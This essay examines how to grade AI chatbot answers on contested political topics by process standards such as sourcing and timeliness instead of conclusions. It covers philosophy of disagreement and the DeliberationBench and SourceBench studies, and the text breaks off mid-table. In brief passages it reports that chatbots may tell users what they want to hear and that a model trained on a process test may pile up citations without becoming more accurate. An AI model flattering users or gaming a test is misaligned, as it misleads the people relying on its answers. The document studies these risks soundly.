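# Judging AI answers on contested topics by process rather than conclusions

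## What it means to judge an answer by its process

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about abortion, tariffs, immigration and war, and newsrooms, researchers, companies and governments now want to grade those answers. Grading is easy when everyone agrees on the correct answer. If a chatbot gives the wrong number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup, supporters of every party will agree that it made a mistake. A contested topic is one on which informed people persistently disagree. To mark an answer on such a topic wrong, an evaluator has to take a side first, and readers on the other side have little reason to accept the grade.

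Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist, ran into this problem after US and Israeli forces struck Iran in early 2026 and millions of people asked chatbots what was going on. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall argues that nobody can establish whether an AI's account of a contested event is unbiased by checking whether it takes the side they like. Some faults are visible without taking a side, though. When Forum AI asked ChatGPT why the two countries had bombed Iran, the whole answer rested on reporting by one outlet, Al Jazeera. A supporter and an opponent of the strikes can both count the sources and get to one. (Hall advises Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so the company has a stake in the approach.)

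### The basic terms

A conclusion standard compares an answer's conclusion with one the evaluator believes is correct. It therefore always contains a content judgment, which is a decision about what is true, important or reasonable in the dispute itself. A process standard tests how an answer was made or presented and leaves open which conclusion is right. Evaluators use process standards to try to grade without a content judgment, usually because they think informed people can disagree in good faith.

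Four process standards matter most:

- Provenance is where the information in an answer comes from, and how good those sources are.
- Sourcing transparency is whether a reader can see which source stands behind each claim and check it, which includes citation support: whether the cited page actually contains the claim.
- Timeliness is whether an answer reflects the evidence available when the model gave it, and whether a reader can tell how old the information is.
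- Fact-opinion separation means marking which statements are factual claims and which are views, and naming the people who hold the views.

Newsrooms already grade AI answers in roughly this way. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), a study by European public broadcasters, journalists graded answers on five criteria, including sourcing and the separation of opinion from fact.

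Even-handedness means treating opposing sides of a question with the same care, depth and willingness to engage. It is harder to see in a single answer. A model that declines to write a speech for one party looks cautious, but if it writes a comparable speech for the other party, it is biased. Readers can detect that bias only by comparing the two responses.

Raters tend to end up judging content even when they apply standards that seemed to be only about process. Hall's description of a good answer includes admitting uncertainty, giving the strongest version of each position, being equally up to date on both sides, and being decisive when the evidence is overwhelming. A rater can check a source's date by looking at it, but has to decide whether the evidence is overwhelming, and on many contested topics that is what the two sides disagree about.

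### Disputes of fact, disputes of value

Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a dispute of fact. There is presumably a true answer for any particular increase in any particular place, and better data could bring economists closer to it, but evaluators don't yet have an answer key that both sides would accept. Whether abortion is wrong is largely a dispute of value. People can agree on every medical fact about a pregnancy and still disagree about whether ending it is wrong, so more data may not help at all.

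Most political questions mix facts with value judgments. Whether Congress should raise the minimum wage depends on how many jobs an increase would eliminate, and also on how to weigh a lost job against higher pay for the people who keep theirs. An answer can go wrong by presenting that weighing as a finding of economics, or by treating a well-measured quantity as just another opinion. A rater can often catch the first error from the wording alone, but has to know what researchers have measured to catch the second.

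### Three things people call "process"

People discussing process tend to conflate the steps a model took to produce an answer, the features a reader can see in the answer, and the procedure evaluators use to grade it.

Production covers the data that shaped the model, the searches it ran, and the pages it opened or ignored. Little of this shows in the finished text. To expose some of it, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) built *Polistemics*, a set of tests based on the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave three models a passage of evidence about a party's position and asked each model to report that position. In one variant, they replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A" but kept the passage. Performance changed with the label, which suggests that the models were drawing on prior ideas about the parties as well as on the passage. A reader could not detect this from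 a single answer, even if its citations were in order.

The same study grades answers in two steps. First, three LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers against written criteria, answer yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it praises the party's stance or presents the party's views as facts. The study takes the majority answer to each question, and a separate rule then determines whether the text passes. Neither step requires anyone to decide whether a party's policy is good. Separating the steps matters because the same behavior isn't right in every setting. Hedging, for example, is appropriate when the evidence is vague but not when it is clear. Average scores on the German questions fell from 97% with clear evidence to 80% when the passages contradicted each other.

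Careful grading does not make the criteria neutral, however. A panel could follow the same steps flawlessly while grading answers by whether they match its own view of immigration. A process standard applies to how an answer is produced and presented, which is separate from whether the grading is fair.

### Three senses of neutrality

People who defend process standards often describe them as ideology-neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. They note that even silence tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so a system can still get closer to it. They also distinguish neutral intentions, which outsiders cannot see,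 from neutral consequences, which are hard to predict.

For a grading standard it helps to distinguish three senses. Take the rule "factual claims must rest on peer-reviewed research".

The rule's wording is neutral because it names no side, but its application is neutral only if raters of any politics apply it alike. An evaluator can test this by giving the same answers to conservative and progressive raters and comparing their marks. Laws can also be worded neutrally but applied unequally. In the well-known case *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the US Supreme Court considered a San Francisco laundry ordinance that officials enforced against Chinese owners but not others. The Court held unanimously, as the Federalist Society recounts, that the biased enforcement violated equal protection despite the law's impartial wording.

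A rule is neutral in effect if it does not burden one side more than the other. The peer-review rule could easily fail this test. A side whose case rests on court records, local reporting or religious teaching will lose marks that a side with support among university economists keeps. But an unequal burden does not show that a rule is unfair. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of available information may itself differ between political viewpoints, in which case any decent test of sources will burden one side more. To tell whether the rule is skewed or one side's evidence is weaker, someone has to assess the evidence. That is a judgment about content, and the need for it is the main reason to be wary of the phrase "ideology-neutral" without a qualifier.

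### An invented example: the minimum wage

Suppose two chatbots answer the question "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" Both answers and the studies in them are invented for this example. A rater gives up to two points for each of the four standards.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Yes, increases cost low-paid workers jobs | No, increases cost few jobs or none |
| Provenance | Four peer-reviewed studies: 2 | Four peer-reviewed studies: 2 |
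| Sourcing transparency | A working link for each claim, and each page supports it: 2 | The same: 2 |
| Timeliness | Gives every date, the latest being 2026: 2 | The same: 2 |
| Fact-opinion separation | Attributes "the losses outweigh the raises" to opponents of increases: 2 | Attributes "the raises are worth the risk" to supporters: 2 |
| Total | 8 out of 8 | 8 out of 8 |

The method is meant to produce this tie. The rater has not taken a side, and a reader can check each answer. Each would also score higher than a third answer that asserted either conclusion without sources.

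Suppose the recent literature holds forty studies, of which fifteen find clear job losses and twenty-five find little or no effect. Answer A took all four of its studies from the fifteen, and Answer B took all four from the twenty-five. Every citation is accurate, but both answers mislead readers about the state of the research. The score also doesn't reflect what each answer measures. Job losses among teenagers after a large increase are a different quantity from job losses among all workers after a small one, so both answers might be right about what they measure.

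An evaluator could also require the studies in an answer to reflect the balance of the literature. That rule would catch both answers, but to apply it the rater needs a list of the studies that count, a view on whether a weak study counts as much as a strong one, and a threshold for a "clear" loss. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage disagree about these things too. A more modest rule would require an answer to mention serious findings against its own conclusion. To apply it, the rater only has to know that such findings exist and are serious. Deciding what is "serious" still takes some judgment of content, but far less than ruling on the minimum wage.

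### Where the idea comes from

Journalists faced a version of this problem a century ago. In 1920 the American writer Walter Lippmann and the journalist Charles Merz published a long study of how *The New York Times* had covered the Russian Revolution, and found what they called unconscious bias. In a talk published by ISOJ as *Objectivity is Not Neutrality* (2021), Tom Rosenstiel, then head of the American Press Institute, said people concluded from the study that journalists could never be personally objective, but their methods of reporting and presentation could be. Lippmann wanted reporters to train in weighing evidence, and wanted every news item to state whether it came from an agency, a reporter or a press bureau. He thought a society as varied as the United States could hope to share a method, but not a set of aims.

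Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel write in *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification* that in the original idea of objectivity, "the method is objective, not the journalist." They ask reporters to add nothing that was not there, deceive nobody, be open about their methods and motives, rely on their own original reporting, and be humble. Most of these rules also apply to chatbots, but the one about original reporting mostly does not. A chatbot answering a question about a war has usually not interviewed anyone or visited the area, so the quality of other people's reporting matters even more.

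Kovach and Rosenstiel also anticipated the problem with the two minimum-wage answers. They consider it a form of deception when journalists pick sources to express their own view and then write it up in a neutral voice. An answer can have a calm tone and citations whether or not its claims were carefully checked.

The ideal also did not always work as its founders hoped. In the discussion after Rosenstiel's talk, Kathleen McElroy, who directed the journalism school at the University of Texas at Austin, said that newsrooms had used the word "objectivity" to give less weight to voices outside a white, male default. Her complaint is about how newsrooms applied the ideal. McElroy also recalled that about ten years after Lippmann's study, a *Times* correspondent, Walter Duranty, won a Pulitzer Prize despite deeply flawed reporting on Ukraine.

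### Why it matters for AI now

A US federal memorandum of December 2025 requires the AI systems that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. Shortly before the deadline, Hall wrote that agencies had no established method for evaluating models on bias and accuracy.

A small but growing share of the public also uses chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. The figures come from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

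The numbers are similar for elections. In October 2026, 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that group, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The breakdown within that group is based on 427 people, with a margin of error of nearly six points.

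Such surveys probably miss a lot of exposure to AI, because they count only people who know they are consulting it. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a 2026 newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, cites a poll in which 62% of US voters planned to learn about candidates through Google Search. Google now places AI summaries in many of its results, and some of those voters will read one and think of it as an ordinary search result.

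In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll of US adults, 20% said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 9% were very or extremely confident that such information is reliable and factual. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users, and that a third of those who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot whether a source is reliable. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about links, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. So more than half of the people who use chatbots for news in these markets do not regularly open the sources, and judge the answer mostly by what they can see in it.

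## The argument for process standards, premise by premise

The case for grading AI answers by process has four premises:

1. A fair evaluator does not assume the disputed conclusion.
2. An evaluator can assess the process features of an answer, such as its sources and dates, without assuming that conclusion.
3. Those features are signs of reliability, meaning that answers with them are more often correct.
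4. The opposing sides can accept those features as standards.

Therefore, process standards give a fair measure of how reliable an answer is.

The argument needs all four premises. Grading answers on spelling, for example, would be fair, and both sides might accept it, but the grades would give readers almost no help in deciding whether to believe the answers. And if one side rejects the standards, its supporters will treat the grades as they would grades from a partisan.

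The claims about reliability and acceptance are empirical. Researchers can measure whether well-sourced answers are more often correct, and can ask conservatives and progressives whether they accept a standard. Data cannot settle the claim that a fair evaluator does not assume the conclusion, because that claim is about fairness. Premise 2 is partly empirical. Researchers can use analysis to consider whether checking a date requires an opinion about tariffs, but they need experiments to find out whether raters keep such opinions out of their marks.

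### Premise 1: a fair evaluator does not assume the disputed conclusion

Suppose an evaluator believes that tariffs protect jobs, marks a chatbot down for concluding that they don't, and then cites the low mark as evidence that the chatbot is unreliable about trade. The evaluator has learned only that the chatbot disagrees with them.

Philosophers who study disagreement have a principle against this, which David Christensen calls Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). When you decide how much weight to give someone who disagrees with you about a claim, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own view of that claim. Otherwise you could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that the claim is true, so they must be wrong.

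Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably say "it's $43, so you must have made a mistake". Even opponents of the principle usually agree that the first friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

Independence does not always require people to give way. Suppose the first friend did the sum on paper, checked it, and repeated it several times on a calculator, and the other claims to have done the same and still says $45. That would be strange, and the first friend knows that they are sober and not joking but can't be as sure about the other. They can therefore stay fairly confident of $43. Christensen points out that this reasoning does not rely on the answer being $43. The friend could have reasoned this way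 before seeing the bill.

That suggests testing process standards by asking whether the rater could have written down the reason for a mark before learning what the answer concluded. "The link is dead" passes this test, and "it plays down the job losses" probably fails.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends a related rule, the equal weight view. When you find that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should match the chance you would have given yourself of being right before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. This works well for arithmetic, but Elga shows why it requires a smaller change in confidence in politics. Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, disagree about abortion. Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks how likely Beth is to be right. Ann still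 has her views on whether human beings have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and she thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So she concludes that Beth is probably wrong about abortion too.

Ann could try to set aside the whole cluster of questions. Elga replies that this would remove so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about what she then thought of Beth. Evaluators have the same problem. A rater who ignores their own opinion on abortion may still consider a religious bioethics journal, or a reproductive-rights group's research, a weak source because of their beliefs about related questions.

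Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), rejects the equal weight view. He argues that someone who has reasoned well about the evidence need not move halfway toward someone who has reasoned badly. In one of his cases, which Christensen discusses, two people who consider each other equally able study the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in some claim. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, even though one of them had read the evidence correctly. In another case, the two arrive at 70% and 90% and settle on 80%, although the evidence still supports 20%. Kelly instead proposes the Total Evidence View, which holds that what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and what others made of it.

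Christensen replies that Independence covers only the response to the disagreement itself, so the person who misread the evidence had a separate reason to revise and is still at fault for missing it. But Christensen (2018) acknowledges that principles of this kind face apparent counterexamples, and the worry that such principles stop people from using evidence they plainly have. Some defenders have tried to repair the principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents new counterexamples to Christensen's wording and then offers a version meant to avoid them.

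Kelly's objection concerns what a person should believe, so it has more force against a private thinker than against an evaluator. Someone who has studied tariffs for years may be entitled to conclude that a chatbot is wrong about them. But an evaluator publishes marks for people who don't share that conclusion, and a mark that depends on it gives them no reason to change their minds. Similarly, a judge who privately believes a defendant is guilty still has to apply the rules of evidence.

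If one side has much better evidence, though, a grade that ignores this leaves out something readers would want to know. The more lopsided the evidence, the more this omission matters, so the premise is plausible only for topics that really are contested, and someone has to decide which topics those are.

### Premise 2: an evaluator can assess process without assuming the conclusion

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject, or none confident enough to use. A fair evaluator tries to adopt roughly this position on purpose. Goldman compares the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. For experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

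- The arguments they exchange. A novice who can't assess the evidence may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does.
- Agreement from other experts. This counts only to the extent that they think for themselves. A second expert adds weight only if they would be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's hundred devoted followers add nothing.
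- Appraisals by people who are in a position to judge experts, including degrees and professional accreditation.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
- Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence.

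Most of these have a counterpart in an AI answer. For instance, if a chatbot cites five articles that all rewrite the same agency report, a rater who applies Goldman's point about followers will count them as one source.

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), is more optimistic than Goldman. Ordinary citizens cannot check a climate model, but Anderson argues that they can judge whether the scientists vouching for it are trustworthy and whether the trustworthy ones agree. Her criteria cover expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which includes answering critics. For expertise, she ranks a doctorate above a bachelor's degree, and an active researcher above someone who only holds the doctorate. She applies her criteria to global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to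 the web can easily use them. But she reports a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus, so either many people don't apply the criteria or applying them is harder than she concludes.

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, argues that it is much harder. To judge how strongly agreement among experts supports a claim, a layperson has to know whether the experts reached their views independently, and no scientist is fully independent. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. The healthy amount of deference varies from field to field, and only an insider can tell what it is. So when critics of climate science dismiss the consensus as groupthink, a layperson can't refute them by pointing to how many scientists agree.

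Levy finds the same problem with the other criteria. Both sides of long disputes have people with strong credentials. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on mainstream science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Both sides also accuse each other of financial interest. Climate skeptics have industry backers, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Levy concludes that people use these criteria mostly to extend trust from institutions they already believe in to new ones.

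He also argues that if an easily read sign could settle a dispute, it would usually have done so already. So the topics that remain contested tend to be the ones where such signs are missing or where both sides can claim them.

Kelly raises a further difficulty in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), arguing that charges of bias often rest on the accuser's views about the disputed question. If a newspaper reports the evidence on a gun law as evenly mixed, readers who think the evidence clearly favors the law will find the paper biased against it, and readers who think the evidence clearly goes against the law will find the paper biased in its favor. Neither group needs to be careless, because if either is right about the evidence, a paper that keeps calling it mixed does have a slant. So a rater who marks an answer down for using a biased source may have assumed the disputed conclusion without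 noticing.

Premise 2 holds up fairly well against these objections for citation support and dates, but much less well for provenance. A rater checks citation support by looking for the claim on the cited page, which someone who dislikes the claim can do as well as someone who likes it. Dates are usually just as easy to check. Provenance is harder because judging whether a source is good, or whether five sources are independent, takes knowledge that Levy thinks laypeople lack. An evaluator can hire specialists to judge this, but choosing them is Goldman's original problem.

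### Premise 3: process features are signs of reliability

Good process is likely to go with accuracy. A model that invents a statistic will have trouble linking to a page that contains it, and a model that relies on last year's tariff rates will often be wrong about this year's.

Goldman's account of track records suggests a way to test the connection. A layperson may be unable to judge a statement at one time but easily able to at another. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to look up and see. People who repeatedly predict such events correctly must know something, and laypeople can tell this without learning any astronomy.

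An evaluator could do the same with chatbots by collecting questions whose answers everyone now accepts, measuring whether well-sourced answers to them were more often correct, and then relying on good sourcing where there is no agreed answer. This is probably the best defense of the premise, but the evaluator would be measuring how often well-sourced answers are correct on settled questions, and the argument needs that figure for contested ones.

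In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the philosopher William Alston explained why gaps like this are hard to close. Suppose you want to show that your senses are reliable. You list a thousand times when you seemed to perceive something and it was really there, and conclude that your senses are usually right. But you used your senses to confirm each case. Your premises don't include the claim that your senses are reliable, so the argument isn't circular in the usual way, but you have to rely on your senses to accept the premises. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

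Alston thought that such an argument, though circular, can still justify believing that the senses are reliable if they in fact are. But someone who believes in crystal balls could argue the same way, by checking each of the ball's predictions against the ball.

Rejecting process standards for failing a test that eyesight also fails would be unfair. But contested topics pose a particular problem because the two sides have no agreed way to settle which answers are correct. Both sides may accept a published exam key or a sports result, and an evaluator can use these to score answers. To show that well-sourced answers about the minimum wage are usually correct, someone has to say which answers are correct, and evaluators turned to process standards to avoid saying that.

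Events don't always settle the matter either. Levy's example is the effect of recessions on deaths. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall during a recession. Experts have not resolved this conflict, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure.

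The step from settled to contested questions could also fail simply because good sources often disagree on contested ones, as they did for the two minimum-wage answers that earned full marks for opposite conclusions. On settled questions, good sources mostly agree, so an answer that uses them will usually be right. On contested questions, process marks might separate careful answers from sloppy ones but do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. That would still be useful, but it would fall short of the argument's conclusion.

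A visible sign can also lose its value once people try to produce it. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who isn't good at debating. Similarly, training a model to do well on a process test may produce more citations without improving accuracy.

### Premise 4: the opposing sides can accept the standards

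People who disagree about an outcome often agree about a procedure. Prosecutors and defense lawyers work under the same rules of evidence, and rival teams play under the same referee. How much this agreement achieves depends on what kind of procedure it is, and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offers a useful classification:

- In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is certain to produce it. To divide a cake equally, let the person who cuts it take the last slice.
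- In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if they are guilty, but a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.
- In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and whatever results from a fair procedure is fair. If people freely make fair bets, the distribution of money afterwards is fair, whoever wins.

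Answering a factual question is at best like the trial. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) lists, among other lasting controversies, how far a desire to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. Truman's motives don't depend on how historians now debate them, and no method of research is certain to discover them. A chatbot could weigh the archival evidence very carefully and still be wrong.

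Kelly also lists the question of whether Truman's decision was morally justified, which is harder to classify. If there are moral truths, a good procedure can give the wrong result here too. If there are none, there may be little to judge an answer by except whether it treats the competing views fairly, which is close to Rawls's pure case. People who disagree about the bomb may well also disagree about whether there are moral truths.

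So agreement on a procedure isn't enough for factual questions. Gamblers who accepted the terms of a fair bet have no grounds to complain about the result. But if two historians agreed to settle the question about Truman by tossing a coin, their agreement would not make the coin any more likely to be right. A process standard that both sides accept still has to be a sign of reliability.

Because process standards are imperfect, they can also easily lose people's acceptance. People put up with trials because they believe trials usually reach the right verdict, and they judge this partly by the verdicts they see. If one side keeps losing marks under a sourcing rule, many of its supporters will conclude that the rule is skewed rather than that their case is weak, because they already believe their case is strong.

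The word "can" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the two sides do accept the standards when asked, which a survey can test, or that they would accept them if they were reasonable. The second reading is harder to refute with a survey, but it leaves the evaluator to decide who is reasonable, a word that Rawls deliberately left vague, as Fisher and colleagues note. They also point out that political neutrality already involves endorsing values such as tolerance and civility. Someone who believes that presenting both sides of the abortion debate is itself wrong understands the procedure and rejects it, so a clearer explanation won't win them over.

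### DeliberationBench: the argument as an AI evaluation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) make the procedural argument explicitly in *DeliberationBench*, where they apply it to the closely related problem of how to tell whether chatbots have a good or bad influence on people's political views. An evaluator who decides which way views ought to move has taken a side, so *DeliberationBench* compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. People can accept this standard without agreeing on where opinions should go, as long as they agree that deliberation is a legitimate way to change them.

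The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey them again. The benchmark takes 65 policy proposals from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. Three polls covered political questions such as taxes, voting rules and energy, and the fourth covered how AI chatbots should behave.

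In the experiment, 4,088 US participants rated proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss the policy topic, and a control group talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

| | US political questions | AI policy questions |
|---|---|---|
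| Average size of the change in a participant's rating | 0.94 points | 1.30 points |
| Participants who said the conversation changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Association with opinion shifts in the deliberative polls | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| The same association in the travel group | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |

A p-value of 0.02 means that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 2% of the time. So on average, chatbots tended to move opinion on these proposals in the same direction as deliberation had, and nothing in the travel group's results suggests that merely chatting with a model was the cause. The association also held within party groups. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models.

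The chatbots differed from deliberation in one respect. The polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and Republican by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they did not test this explanation.

The benchmark that Hewitt and colleagues call procedural measures which way people's opinions moved. It scores a chatbot by comparing those shifts with the shifts in deliberative polls, so a chatbot that moved people in the same directions through flattery would score as well as one that gave them good reasons. The researchers accept that similar shifts don't prove a similar mechanism. The benchmark is perhaps best described as a conclusion standard that gets its conclusions from a trusted process.

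The four premises show where that trust could fail. Someone has to choose a deliberative poll's briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can do so from a "view from nowhere". To support reliability, they cite research showing that participants learn facts. That is a good sign, but it doesn't establish that participants move toward better policies. On acceptance, they argue that talking to people who disagree is not clearly associated with any political group in a liberal democracy, though they admit that the ideal comes from a Western liberal tradition. This is an argument that people should accept the standard, but the experiment doesn't show whether participants would accept a deliberative poll as the standard, because it measured how their opinions changed and how they rated the conversations.

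Hewitt and colleagues also treat deliberation as an imperfect procedure in Rawls's sense. They say it would be a mistake to penalize a chatbot for moving users in the opposite direction from the poll if it did so by giving them better information. They advise investigating large divergences one by one. The investigator will have to decide whether the chatbot's information was better, which is a content judgment.

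## Provenance and the rating of sources

An evaluator judges an answer's provenance by finding out where its information came from and how good those sources are. For images and video, "provenance" usually refers more narrowly to a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of which device or program made it and how anyone edited it later. Such a record could show that a photograph of a school damaged in a war was taken with a particular camera on a particular day, but not whether the caption is true or whether the website that published the photograph is a good source on the war.

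A rater can look up who owns a newspaper, but judging how good its reporting is usually requires some view of what happened. Rating schemes tend to combine both into a single number.

### Scoring the sources of an answer

Evaluators usually list the pages an answer cites, classify each page, rate it, and combine the ratings. In an invented example, a chatbot explains who caused an explosion at a power plant during a war. It cites a statement by one side's defense ministry, a news-agency report, an article in a state-controlled newspaper, a press release from the plant's operator, and a forum thread.

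A list of the sources an answer cites is easy to make but incomplete, because it leaves out pages the model opened but did not cite. A model could take its whole account from a forum and cite only a news agency.

Classifying sources is harder than it looks. Many schemes give their highest rating to primary documents such as the ministry's statement, which is excellent evidence of what the ministry said but weak evidence of who caused the explosion. Calling an outlet "state-controlled" also takes judgment, since many respected broadcasters are publicly funded. A sensible test is whether the outlet can publish things its government dislikes, but governments and their critics often disagree about whether it can.

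The evaluator can rate the pages by reading each one or by using an existing rating of the outlet. Using an existing rating takes much less work, but reliability can vary within an outlet. When Wikipedia's editors voted in 2017 to treat the *Daily Mail* as unreliable, they added that it was reliable on some subjects, such as sports and entertainment, according to Nieman Lab.

The last step, averaging the ratings, can hide a serious fault. If four pages score 5 out of 5 and one scores 1, the average is 4.2, even if the weak page is the only source for the death toll. Scoring the answer by its worst source would catch this, but would also give a good answer a low score for one careless link on a trivial point. Neither method shows whether four of the pages rewrite the same agency report. A page can also have a good rating without containing the claim it is cited for.

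### SourceBench

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, rated 3,996 web pages that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. The systems were eight language models, Google Search, and three AI search tools. The questions came in equal numbers from five collections, covering shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking, argumentative questions and questions from the forum Quora. Each page gets a score from 1 to 5 on eight metrics:

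| Metric | What earns a 5 | GPT-5 (ranked first) | Tavily (ranked last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | Fully answers the question | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Factual accuracy | Claims cite primary sources | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Objectivity | Clinical tone, several viewpoints | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Freshness | Dated or updated recently | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Ownership | Names its leaders, funding and address | 4.8 | 4.0 |
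| Author accountability | Named author with credentials | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Domain authority | Government, university, major news site | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Layout clarity | No intrusive ads | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The overall score gives the first three metrics 1.5 times the weight of the others and scales the total to 100. GPT-5 scored 89.1, Grok-4.1-Fast 83.4, and the search tool Gensee 81.8. The other nine systems, including Google Search in seventh place, scored between 78.3 and 81.5, so their order means little. GPT-5's sources overlapped least with Google's top results, while more than half of Tavily's sources were among those results.

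An LLM judge did the grading, and two graduate students scored 45 pages by hand to calibrate it. Jin and colleagues report that the judge stayed within half a point of the students on every metric, but their table lists average errors of 0.54 for ownership, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness. The judge's worked examples also came from those 45 pages, so its errors on new pages may be larger. One of the researchers works for the company behind Gensee, which matters because the study recommends investing in high-quality search tools.

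Several of the judge's instructions contain judgments about content. A page earns 4 for factual accuracy if it "aligns with consensus" and 2 if it presents "fringe theories", so on a contested topic the judge has to decide what the consensus is. The lowest score covers claims that are false, debunked or dangerous, although a dangerous claim can be true. Any .gov or .edu site automatically receives 5 for domain authority. Although this rule names no side, it favors whichever side holds office. A White House page defending tariffs would get a 5, and so would one attacking them after a change of president.

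The scheme also partly counts the same thing three times. Scores for ownership, authorship and domain authority tend to rise together, so an established institution scores higher than a new campaign group on all three. That may be fair if institutions are more reliable, but their critics dispute that they are.

The 20 argumentative questions come closest to contested topics. Grok scored 90.4 on them and GPT-5 scored 90.2, although the study's text puts GPT-5 first on every type of question. Jin and colleagues also graded the written answers to these questions. Good sources did not ensure that an answer told readers about the dispute. GPT-5, which had the best sources overall, did best at covering a range of perspectives but scored only 0.38 for acknowledging that a dispute exists, compared with 0.72 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose sources ranked ninth.

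### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard, a New York company founded in 2018 by the journalists Steven Brill and L. Gordon Crovitz, rates whole outlets instead of single pages. Its scores now cover more than 35,000 publishers. NewsGuard sells the scores to advertisers, among others, and has offered them to AI companies since 2023 (Sibarium, 2026, *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*). It also runs its own chatbot, which answers only from about 12,000 sources that its journalists consider generally reliable. The source rating therefore determines what an answer can draw on, rather than only being used to grade it afterwards. The chatbot reached five European countries in September 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*).

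NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists nine, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. The right-hand column below sorts the criteria by how far a rater can apply them without judging the content of the news.

| Criterion | Points | Can a rater check it without judging content? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | No |
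| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | No |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | Partly |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Partly |
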